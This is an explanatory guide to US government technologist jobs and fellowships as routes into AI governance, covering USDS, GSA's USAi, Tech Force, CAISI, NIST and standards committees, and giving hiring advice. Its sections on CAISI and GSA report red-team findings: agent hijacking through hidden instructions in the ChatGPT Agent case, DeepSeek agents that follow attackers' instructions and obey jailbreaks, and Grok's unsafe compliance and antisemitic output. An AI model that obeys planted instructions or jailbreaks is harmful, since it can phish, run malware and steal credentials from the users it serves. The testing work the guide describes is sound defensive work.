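# Government technologist roles as a path into AI governance

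## Government jobs for technologists and how they bear on AI governance

Government technologists are people whom public agencies hire for their skill in software, data, security or machine learning rather than in policy or law. In the United States, they rebuild benefits websites, test AI models, draft technical standards and brief members of Congress. AI governance means the laws, rules, contracts and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Career advisers who worry about AI risk often tell engineers that a technical job in government is a good way to take part in AI governance.

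*Techies Wanted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for technologists working in government based on two observations. First, proposals for governing AI tend to leave out the technical details. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told agencies to produce guidance and benchmarks for auditing dangerous capabilities, but didn't settle what either should contain. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made companies liable for harm and left them to work out their own safety policies. Second, many of the people with authority over AI don't understand it well enough to supply the missing details. The post describes an influential policymaker who hadn't known that fine-tuning a model (training a finished model a little further, which can remove its safeguards) takes a small fraction of the computing power of the original training. After learning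 this, the policymaker apparently came to support restricting the open release of some models.

That is one second-hand anecdote, and President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. The general point still holds. A rule that restricts models with some dangerous property is useless without a test for that property, and somebody has to write the test. But the proposals also leave open how much risk to accept, which no engineer can measure. And while the argument supports having technical knowledge close to decisions, an engineer in just any government job won't necessarily supply it.

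How much a technologist can affect AI governance depends a lot on where they work. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, distinguishes formal from informal power. Formal power is legal authority, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security's control over exports of advanced AI chips or the Federal Trade Commission's ability to sue technology companies. Informal power is the ability to influence those who hold formal power, through research, coordination or getting issues onto the agenda. The guide assesses a workplace by whether it controls money or rules directly, or can reliably influence a body that does. It adds that much of a policy's effect depends on how agencies, where most government technologists work, interpret it and carry it out.

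A civil servant is a nonpartisan employee whose job does not end when the administration changes. A political appointee is an official chosen by the administration who usually leaves with it. The great majority of agency staff are civil servants, but many technologists hold term appointments, which are federal jobs with a fixed end date that the agency may extend up to a limit. A federal job begins with a trial period, during which the employee has few protections against dismissal. Direct-hire authority lets an agency hire qualified applicants without ranking them or applying veterans' preference. The general federal pay scale is divided into GS grades, but some agencies use broader pay bands instead.

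### Four kinds of work

The jobs differ most in what the technologist actually does.

- Building or buying government systems, usually on a digital service team. The technologist helps decide how an agency's own AI tools behave. A contract term can also bind an AI company where a published guideline cannot.
- Testing AI models, chiefly at CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that was once the US AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. An evaluation, meaning a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, can alert officials to a danger before the public meets it. Any rule that applies only to dangerous models also depends on such a test.
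- Writing standards, at CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or on outside committees. A voluntary standard binds nobody until a law, contract or regulator refers to it. After that, wording that engineers settled years earlier can become an obligation.
- Advising lawmakers, as a congressional staff member or fellow. Only Congress can pass binding national laws, and it sets the budgets of the agencies that do the other three kinds of work. An adviser who understands fine-tuning can correct a bill while it is still a draft.

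### What a digital service team does

The White House founded the US Digital Service (USDS) in 2014, after HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance site, failed at launch. *Impact Report 2024* (U.S. Digital Service, 2024) describes how USDS lent small mixed teams to agencies, where they worked beside staff and contractors. A team might repair a system, help buy a new one or help the agency hire its own engineers. Once the agency could manage on its own, the team returned to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, for its next assignment. Because USDS sat inside OMB, it also advised on the technical consequences of policy decisions, which is informal power in the sense above.

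Its work on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is a fair example of its projects. When pandemic rules lapsed in 2023, states had to renew the coverage of tens of millions of people. The law required them to renew automatically wherever they could, using data that government already held. Some states handled more than half their renewals that way and others less than a tenth. The USDS team interviewed caseworkers, then went to Michigan and worked with state staff and vendors to trace how people moved through the renewal system. Together they changed the software to match the state's policy and connected it to more data sources, and the number of people whose coverage was renewed with less paperwork more than doubled. Ten more states then got the same help.

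USDS and the federal Medicaid office found a system error in 29 states that had wrongly removed coverage from more than 400,000 children and families. The states then restored it. These are USDS's own figures, and a team reporting on its own work will choose favorable examples. Still, the case strongly supports the view that implementation is policy, because the software did not do what the law required, and it took people who understood both to find the error.

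### Choosing the government's AI models

The same problem is more serious with AI systems. A policy may require an agency's AI to be safe and tested, but someone must still pick the model, choose the tests and decide when a person checks the output.

Technologists did much of this for USAi, a platform where federal employees can try AI models from several companies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and runs shared technology for other agencies, launched it as a six-month trial in August 2025. According to GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*, a product management fellow led the plan for the chat tool, and an engineering fellow stabilised and improved its code. Their team added access controls, privacy protections, and the guardrails and standing instructions that steer the models. It also prepared the documents for an "authority to operate", the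 security approval a federal system needs before launch.

Other GSA staff tested the models. In a summer 2025 interview for FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok*, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said the agency approves models by "family". Its coders red-team each family, meaning they attack it in several ways. They run it with no system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers), then with an ordinary one, then with a hostile one. They score it on performance and on harms such as hate speech, and the results go to a safety board.

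Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, put the arrangement under pressure. It produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler replies in July 2025, but in September GSA (2025) announced an agreement that made it available to federal agencies until March 2027. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) cites unnamed insiders who said that Grok was still not on USAi five months later, largely because of safety concerns. GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on the site, but the site offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. A GSA team had reported to agency leaders that Grok had "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". A senior GSA official replied that the agency had followed its procedures and meant to keep Grok on schedule.

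If that account is right, the testers' findings helped keep a model off the government's shared platform for months. They did not stop the government from buying it. Technical staff at the Pentagon had even less effect. The responsible-AI team there had sent its superiors similar warnings about Grok, but the department still said it looked forward to deploying Grok on its own platform. The team's head, Matthew Johnson, resigned in February 2026, partly because he felt that safety had become an afterthought, according to The Wall Street Journal.

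The clearer example of human review comes from the UK. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the team behind the government's chatbot for public services set up automatic monitoring that flags possible safety and quality problems in live use for a person to check. The team also reads conversation logs and failure cases to decide what to fix next.

The American testers' reach may be growing. *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) reported in October that GSA now charges agencies for USAi and in return handles buying and testing for them. Agencies that rely on this service also rely on GSA's judgement of the models. The same month, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) described AI contract terms that GSA had released for immediate use, ahead of formal rulemaking. Such terms give the government formal power, and people who know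 how the models work can help make them enforceable.

Most digital service work modernises services and does not touch frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time. USDS's current recruiting page, the U.S. DOGE Service's *How we work*, tells engineers that its technology "is not bleeding edge" and lists projects including Medicare systems, veterans' benefits, the student aid form and federal hiring. USDS also did not pick its projects for their bearing on AI. In 2024 its administrator, Mina Hsiang, told FedScoop that it took on a little over a quarter of the requests it received, and that it weighed the size and vulnerability of the affected population and how much people's livelihoods depended on the service. Even the USAi team deals with frontier models only as a customer. It can decline a model, but it has no say in how the developer trains it or whether the developer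 releases it to everyone else.

### What happened to USDS and 18F

The U.S. Digital Service (USDS) had 230 staff in 2024, according to its *USDS by the numbers*. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service, which kept the old initials. He also created a temporary organisation inside it, to run until 4 July 2026, for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk led at first. The older USDS team remained a permanent body, and according to Nextgov/FCW's *The U.S. DOGE Service is still hiring* (2025), the two groups hardly worked together.

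The permanent team still shrank fast. *21 tech staffers quit from DOGE en masse* (Slodysko and Tau, 2025), an Associated Press report, draws on the resignation letter of staff who left. The staff wrote that on the day after the inauguration, visitors, some of whom would not give their names, interviewed them and asked about political loyalty. In mid-February the service dismissed about 40 people, most of them designers, product managers and human resources or contracting staff, and only one an engineer. About 65 people remained, and 21 of them resigned on 25 February, writing that they would not use their skills to "dismantle critical public services".

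Forty dismissed and 65 remaining makes 105, less than half the 2024 staff, so either many people had already left or the counts cover different groups. In Nextgov/FCW's *Dozens of employees at U.S. DOGE Service dismissed* (2025), one dismissed employee put the February cuts nearer to 50. Staffing still clearly fell from its 2024 level. By July 2025, an unnamed source told Nextgov/FCW that about 25 people were left, while the service was trying to fill 40 posts. By November it had about 50 people, a little over a fifth of the 2024 figure, according to an unnamed source in Defense One's *DOGE is no longer a 'centralized entity,' personnel chief says*. A White House shutdown plan from October listed 45 DOGE employees, which is roughly consistent with that count.

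DOGE disbanded 18F, GSA's digital consulting group, in 2025. About 20,000 technology workers left government that year, according to NOTUS's *DOGE Is Officially Ending. Agencies Are Hiring Again*. One person quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *21 legacy USDS staffers resign rather than work for DOGE* (2025) predicted that government would rely more on contractors while losing the ability to hold them accountable. That ability matters especially for AI, since agencies mostly buy their models and need staff who can tell whether a vendor's claims are true.

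Ethics officials confirmed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that the temporary organisation ended on schedule on 4 July 2026 (GAO, *DOGE*, 2026). The permanent USDS continued, and NOTUS found that by mid-2026 it was refilling the posts of people who had quit or lost their jobs the year before.

### What Tech Force is for

The largest new opening for technologists is Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, launched in December 2025. It places mostly early-career engineers and data scientists in agencies for two years, in posts that are not political appointments. Its first target is about 1,000 people, and about 500 engineers had started by 17 November 2026, according to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026).

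OPM describes the mission of Tech Force recruits as accelerating AI adoption in government, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches Tech Force to recruit technologists to government*. *You can make up to $200K working in Trump’s new ‘Tech Force’* (Smith, 2025) lists their assignments as AI implementation, application development and data modernisation. A later branch, War Force, recruits software engineers for the Pentagon. None of these descriptions mentions overseeing AI companies or setting rules for anyone outside government. Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that supports federal workers, said the programme seemed to overlap heavily with what USDS used to do.

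Tech Force placements are therefore jobs in adopting AI, and they bear on governance only in the way digital service work does. An engineer who builds a claims tool at the Treasury may well have to choose a model and decide how to test it, as GSA's staff did. But each agency decides whether a placement includes such choices, so an applicant would have to ask.

The programme also brings in some engineering managers on leave from its partner companies, which include Microsoft, Meta and xAI. They become full-time federal employees under the usual ethics rules, but they may keep their company shares, and many will presumably return to their old employers. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told FedScoop that government and company lawyers had reviewed the possible conflicts of interest and that he did not expect them to be an obstacle. Rob Shriver, a former acting director of OPM, asked what rules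 would guard against such conflicts. They are most concerning when a manager on leave from an AI company helps an agency decide which company's AI to buy.

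## What technical staff can influence at CAISI, NIST and standards bodies

Most Tech Force engineers will use AI models as customers, after a company has decided to sell the models. CAISI's staff can test some models earlier, because several developers give the centre access before release. An engineer there has an unusual chance to get a model fixed before the public can use it. But the centre can't compel anyone to act, and during 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing its findings.

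### Who does what at CAISI

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it and renamed it CAISI in June 2025, according to the House Science Committee (2026). *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a 2026 brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, put CAISI's staff at only 20 to 30 full-time employees, mostly computer scientists, engineers and machine learning experts.

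Job notices show how CAISI's staff divide the work. In 2026 NIST advertised for a Member of Technical Staff on CAISI's Frontier Assessment team. The person hired would design and run evaluations of American and foreign models, build the software that runs them, track how fast AI is progressing and spreading, and explain the findings to officials. They would also help other teams assess cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. A separate cyber team measures how well models can attack computer systems. The Partnerships team manages relations with AI companies and drafts technical guidelines.

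In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan gave CAISI seventeen tasks. The America First Policy Institute's own table has fifteen, so it presumably merged or left out a couple. They fall into four groups:

- Evaluations: testing frontier models for national security risks, studying Chinese models for political bias, checking AI systems for foreign influence, and keeping the tests current.
- Standards: guidance for agencies that run their own evaluations, regular meetings on good practice, and technical standards for high-security data centres and for AI in the intelligence agencies.
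- Security coordination: helping companies guard against spies and malicious insiders, helping to gather intelligence on foreign AI projects, and preparing government and industry for AI-related cyber incidents.
- Research: work with other agencies on understanding and controlling models, and a hackathon.

That is more than one task for every two employees. A new engineer could be responsible for a whole area of work, and some of the seventeen tasks probably get little attention.

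### From access to briefing

Evaluating an unreleased model depends on the developer's agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026). How much the testers see also depends on the developer's consent, including whether they get a version with its safeguards switched off.

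Staff then decide what to measure and build the test. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruiting page from December 2025, lists the cyber skills the agency looks for in a model: finding vulnerabilities, writing code that exploits them and automating an attack. Some tests run automatically and others pair the model with a person. For an automated test, engineers set up a target system, connect the model to the tools a hacker would use, and write a scoring program. They also have to check that the score is meaningful, because a benchmark can be statistically weak and an AI model grading the answers can make mistakes.

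Officials get a briefing on the results, and the developer hears about the flaws and can fix them. In its notice for the cyber team, NIST asks for someone who can turn evaluation results into risk assessments for senior leaders across government.

In September 2025, NIST described how CAISI staff had helped secure ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. Given early access, the staff found two security flaws that at first looked harmless because of the product's other protections. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack, which worked about half the time, let the attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other sites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. NIST was reporting its own success,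 but few government jobs let an engineer change a leading AI product that quickly.

Officials have a harder time acting on what they learn. They can warn the operators of hospitals or power grids, hurry the repair of vulnerable software, refuse to buy the model, or press the company to wait, but only if the right people have the information. Weeks after Anthropic released its Mythos model in spring 2026, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to it, according to the think tank IFP.

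### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI can test a model without anyone's permission if the weights are free to download. Its best-known public study, which NIST released on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Staff ran them on 19 benchmarks, including private tests that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

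The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. One American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

In the security tests, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in simulations. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

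These models are now well out of date, but the study shows how a published evaluation can be useful. A company choosing a model for an AI agent could act on the hijacking result, and outside researchers could dispute the method. The study also shows the limits of staff influence. The Action Plan had directed CAISI to study Chinese models, and Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance. Even when the staff's results are sound, officials can choose the question and use the results to support their own argument.

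### No power to compel

CAISI cannot force a company to submit a model, and it cannot block a release. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a new testing arrangement but did not change this. Developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this arrangement authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

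The order also gives other agencies a larger role than CAISI. It calls for a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which the arrangement applies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross that threshold, while NIST is only one of the bodies the lead departments must consult in designing the process. An engineer who mainly wants to influence where the threshold falls might do better at the NSA.

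Voluntary testing can still matter. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (Taft, 2026) says participation might become an industry norm. But the Congressional Research Service pointed out that voluntary testing leaves gaps if a major developer declines, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The framework issued under the order in August tests only for hacking ability, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

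The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, but it doesn't give the legal basis. Evidence from testers might well inform a decision like that, but the decision is made by people with powers that CAISI lacks.

### What happened to CAISI in 2026

In April, the centre's new director, Collin Burns, was out within days. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. Chris Fall took over soon afterwards.

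In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

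In August, members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped. That month the White House finished its testing framework for frontier models, which it had no plans to publish (Forlini, 2026). A nonprofit sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

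The centre was renamed in the autumn, as the president ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". On 12 October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made. By 8 November the centre still had no permanent director.

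Critics of the move quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, fear that politics will shape the centre's findings, or that officials will alter or mute them to please the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Both could be right. Findings that reach the White House quickly are more useful than findings stuck in the Commerce Department, particularly if a model is about to be released.

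The halt in publication is harder to defend. Without published results, outsiders cannot check the method, and a finding that embarrasses an American company may reach only officials who would rather keep it quiet. The government bought Grok even though GSA's warnings about it had reached agency leaders.

### Budget and legal footing

CAISI had not received more money by November. The Associated Press put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. That fits the America First Policy Institute's figure of $30 million in total since 2024. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) reports a much larger CAISI budget of $55 million for the 2026 financial year, but that figure probably covers AI work across NIST.

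CAISI also has no law establishing it, according to the America First Policy Institute, so a commerce secretary can reshape it, as Lutnick did. Several bills would change that. H.R. 8516 would require NIST's director to establish the centre, subject to funding. The Senate's S. 3952 would create a similar one and extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035, according to a summary on congress.wiki (2026). FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill of this kind, thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends.

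These bills would make the centre harder to abolish, but S. 3952 would leave most of its work voluntary. Making testing compulsory would take legislation more like H.R. 6356, which would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

### How a NIST guideline gains force

Standards work is slower than testing, and its effects can outlast the administration that asked for it. NIST's *AI Standards Architect* (2026), a job notice for CAISI's Partnerships team, illustrates the work. The architect researches a topic, drafts the text, runs working groups, reviews comments and settles technical disputes. NIST usually publishes a draft, invites public comment and revises the draft before issuing a final version.

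The AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's general guide to finding and reducing the risks of an AI system, shows how widely a NIST document can spread. A law that took effect in January 2021 required NIST to write it. NIST asked for public input that July, released drafts in March and August 2022, and published the first version in January 2023. In July 2024 it added a supplement on generative AI, which produces text and images.

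All of this was voluntary. Then in June 2025 Texas enacted an AI law that prohibits certain harmful uses, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A company accused of violating the law can defend itself by showing that it found the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI supplement or another recognised framework. The law refers to the most recent version of the supplement, so when NIST staff revise the supplement, they also change what a company in Texas can rely on.

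Politicians can overrule the drafters, however. The 2025 Action Plan told the Commerce Department to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The drafters have the most influence over technical details on which politicians have no strong view.

### International and European committees

Many AI standards come from outside government. The main international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is run jointly by two global standards organisations, ISO and IEC, and countries take part through their national standards bodies. Members first vote on whether to start a project. A working group of experts then writes a draft, and the committee comments on it. Finally, the national bodies vote on a near-final text, which passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO says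 the process usually takes about three years.

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. It becomes binding on a supplier when a buyer's contract requires certification.

Europe has a more direct route from standard to law. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but they must then prove that those ways are good enough, so for most of them the standard will effectively be the rule.

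An engineer joins these committees through a national body. In the United States, an employer typically pays an annual fee to belong to the national committee that prepares the American position for SC 42, and names its own representatives. In Britain, experts apply to the British Standards Institution's AI committee. National bodies also nominate the experts on JTC 21's working groups. Engineers don't need a government job to take part, though a NIST post like the standards architect's pays for the time.

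For everyone else, the employer usually pays. The main complaint is that this favors large companies, which can afford to send people to years of drafting meetings when most charities and universities can't. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members represented companies or consultancies. Some of that is reasonable because companies know how their systems work, but they also have an interest in requirements they already meet. EU-funded grants have helped some independent experts take part.

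The other complaint is that standards work is slow. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the AI Act standards by April 2025. JTC 21 missed the deadline, and the first standard reached public consultation only in October 2025. A month later the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. Frontier models change several times while a single standard is being drafted, so committee work suits an engineer who can stay for years and who cares about requirements that will still make sense for later models.

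## How to get hired or win a fellowship

An engineer who wants to test frontier models would look first at CAISI. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, none of which is hiring. Employees must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco.

A vacancy may not stay open long. In December 2025 NIST took applications for an AI research scientist at CAISI for less than four weeks. It also warned that the centre's expression-of-interest form is not an application; applications go through USAJobs, the federal jobs site. It makes sense to have a résumé ready, and the 2026 notice for a Member of Technical Staff is the best guide to what it should contain.

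### Applying directly to CAISI

NIST issued that notice under direct-hire authority. Human resources staff read only the first two pages of each résumé, check them against the minimum qualifications, and send everyone who passes to the official making the choice. Those two pages therefore have to show a non-specialist that the applicant meets the minimum qualifications and also impress an expert.

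The checklist has two parts. Applicants must show experience of IT work that demonstrates attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. They also need a year of specialised experience, at one of two levels:

- For the lower pay band, the work must be equivalent to GS-12. The applicant must understand machine learning or software engineering, have done technical AI research or built software systems, and have contributed to team projects.
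- For the higher band, it must be equivalent to GS-14. The applicant needs advanced expertise, and must have designed research methods or systems and led technical teams.

People from industry have no GS grade, so the staff have to judge the level from the description of the work. Education doesn't count, though research done during a PhD might, since NIST accepts unpaid experience. This rule is specific to the job, and NIST requires a degree and transcripts for some other posts.

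Suppose an engineer at a bank has spent 18 months testing a customer-service chatbot. On an industry résumé, the project might read "Owned LLM reliability; cut escalations 30%". That could describe almost any level of work, and a human resources specialist may not know what it means. A version for NIST could read:

> Machine learning engineer, March 2025 to September 2026, 40 hours a week. Designed and built a Python system that tested a chatbot in 1,200 simulated conversations before each release, including attempts to extract account data. Compared its automatic scores with my own grades for 300 conversations, and fixed an error that had hidden one failure in eight. Led two engineers and a security analyst. Briefed the product and legal directors, who delayed a release until we fixed a data leak.

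The entry includes dates and hours because NIST gives no credit for experience without them. The second sentence covers building a system, and the third shows some understanding of machine learning, attention to detail and problem solving. The briefing covers oral communication and, less directly, customer service, which in federal notices includes helping colleagues in other teams. "Designed" and "led" support a case for the higher band, but the engineer should use them only if they are true. The entry also describes work close to CAISI's own, which should interest the official who reads it next.

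NIST also asks four narrative questions. Answers are optional and unscored, but applicants must certify that they wrote them without a consultant or an AI model. The person hired has to pass a drug test and may face random ones later. They must also file a confidential financial disclosure form within 30 days of starting and every year after that. Engineers who hold shares in AI companies should ask about conflicts of interest before accepting an offer, since CAISI tests those companies' models.

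### Tech Force

Tech Force is hiring now, mostly people early in their careers, but its formal experience requirement is no lower than CAISI's. In the Tech Force notice for software engineers that closed in February 2026, OPM asked for one year of specialised experience equivalent to GS-13 or higher, a grade above the minimum for CAISI's lower band. Internships and student organisations could count towards that year. Applicants had to be US citizens or nationals but didn't need a degree.

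OPM does the screening. Applicants who meet the minimum qualifications take an online coding test, for which they should set aside at least 90 minutes. Human resources specialists then review the résumés of those who pass, and reject outright any longer than two pages, a harsher rule than CAISI's. Technical interviews come next. OPM puts applicants who pass them on a shared certificate, a list from which any participating agency can hire for up to a year. Agencies may hold their own interviews before making an offer.

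Just under 10,000 people had applied to Tech Force by March 2026 (Federal News Network, *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates for agencies to consider*, 2026). By mid-April, OPM was offering agencies more than 700 candidates (FedScoop, *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*, 2026). That is about 7% of applicants, though OPM was still preparing more lists of candidates.

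Getting onto a hiring list doesn't guarantee a job. Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, told agencies in June that 1,829 technology candidates from Tech Force and other programmes were available to hire. Like Tech Force, the Presidential Management Fellows programme had OPM choose finalists and left the hiring to agencies. In the ten years before the government ended it in 2025, half the finalists on average never got a federal job, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. This was partly because agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired. Tech Force agencies must fund their fellows' salaries and projects themselves.

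The agency interview is the time to ask what a post involves, because a candidate who turns down one agency may not get an offer from another.

### How far Tech Force has got

Reports on Tech Force often confuse the number of people agencies have selected ("hired") with the number who have started work ("onboarded"). Someone who has been hired may still be waiting for a background check. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) says Kupor had hoped to hire 1,000 people, potentially by the end of March. By late May, the programme had hired 180 to 200 and onboarded about 10. About 60 people were at work in June and about 500 by 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

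So the programme had reached half its target almost eight months after the date Kupor had hoped for. Still, most of those 500 people started within five months, which suggests that agencies have worked out at least some of the process.

Officials gave several reasons for the delay. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that agencies weren't used to hiring from central lists. Their human resources staff were also unsure whether they had to give priority to laid-off federal workers, which Tech Force did not require. The housing department had only just reached background checks in late May. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, complained in June that onboarding took too long even after candidates had been found.

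In an August LinkedIn post, Pete Waterman, who runs FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud services, blamed veterans' preference for hiring delays. His agency then put him on temporary leave. Tech Force applies veterans' preference, unlike CAISI's direct-hire notice, but one official's post isn't enough to show how much it slowed hiring.

Slow onboarding is a problem for applicants who already have jobs. The U.S. Digital Corps' *Application Process* advises candidates not to resign until they have a final offer with a confirmed start date, which is good advice for any federal job. OPM told FedScoop in November that Tech Force was hiring on a rolling basis, and Kupor plans more recruiting for specific departments.

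### The US DOGE Service

The permanent team that used to be the US Digital Service also recruits continuously. According to USDS's *Hiring FAQ*, engineers have a phone call with a recruiter, complete a take-home task within three or four days, and then do up to three interviews. These steps take 16 to 28 business days. The offer, background check and drug test take another 14 to 44, so the whole process should take six weeks to three and a half months.

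The service accepts US citizens and nationals, and they must work in person in the Washington area five days a week. It reads only two pages of a résumé. Its recruiters advise engineers to describe what they did and what resulted, not just list the technologies they used. The service hires mostly generalists and matches them to projects later, so it is hard for applicants to choose AI work in advance.

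### Comparing the fellowships

Fellowships have fixed terms, and some of them reach places that ordinary technical vacancies rarely do, particularly Congress.

| Programme | Aimed at | Placement | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | Early and mid-career technologists | Congressional offices and committees | One year |
| Horizon | People with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technology | Congress, federal agencies and think tanks | Up to two years |
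| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Mid-career and senior technologists | Federal agencies | One year, extendable to two |
| US Digital Corps | Recent graduates | Federal agencies | Two years |

#### TechCongress

TechCongress is a nonprofit that places equal numbers of fellows in Democratic and Republican offices. Its 16 fellows for 2026 arrived in January, before being matched with offices. TechCongress (2026) describes three weeks of training in how Congress works, followed by interviews with offices in February and March. The choice of office matters a great deal because a fellow placed with a member who works on energy may do little work on AI.

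Once placed, fellows do the work of congressional staff. They do research, write memos and letters, and prepare hearings. TechCongress offers two past fellows as examples of the programme at its best. B Cavello worked on algorithmic accountability for Senator Ron Wyden in 2021. In 2022 Wyden introduced a bill that would have made companies assess the effects of their automated decisions, but Congress has not passed it. Lacey Strahm worked on national data privacy for the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2022. The committee approved a privacy bill that July by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it.

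If these are the best cases, a fellow shouldn't expect to see a law pass within the year. But most bills fail no matter who drafts them, and fellows who stay on have more time to see one pass. Connor Sandagata, a 2025 fellow, became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis and covers AI, export controls and permits for data centres. Ilona Bodnar, from the same class, became a technical policy adviser to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, where her work includes AI and how government buys technology.

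#### Horizon

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, another nonprofit, is closer to AI governance. It trains its fellows and helps them find a host, but the host decides whom to take. The programme was active in January 2026, when its fellows joined the TechCongress class at events on Capitol Hill.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for a lot of AI safety research, funded the early Horizon fellowships. Politico reported in 2023 that critics worried this gave the foundation too much influence over AI policy in Congress. Fellows may meet colleagues who share that concern, and should be open about who funds their fellowship. Some Horizon alumni went on to policy jobs, but applicants should ask what share of each class did, since a list of successful alumni doesn't show that.

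#### Presidential Innovation Fellows

The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme survived the cuts of 2025. The administration dismissed some fellows that February, along with other probationary and short-term staff, according to a WIRED report cited in FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*. In April 2026 GSA announced a new class of 17 across ten agencies, a little smaller than the 20 to 35 people the programme used to recruit each time.

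Two of the 17, Yosh Miller and Osazee Paul, went to NIST. GSA did not say whether either would work with CAISI. GSA's examples of fellows' projects are mostly about using technology, such as AI tools that speed up building permits, although one involves implementing a law on reporting cyber incidents.

Applicants to the Presidential Innovation Fellows program must be US citizens or nationals but don't need a degree. According to the program's *Common questions*, experts review the applications and interviews take place online. Fellows can state a preference for a project, but the agencies' needs determine the match. All fellows are based in the Washington area and pay for their own move. Applications have usually opened in late spring, so anyone aiming for the next class can watch for the announcement then.

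#### US Digital Corps

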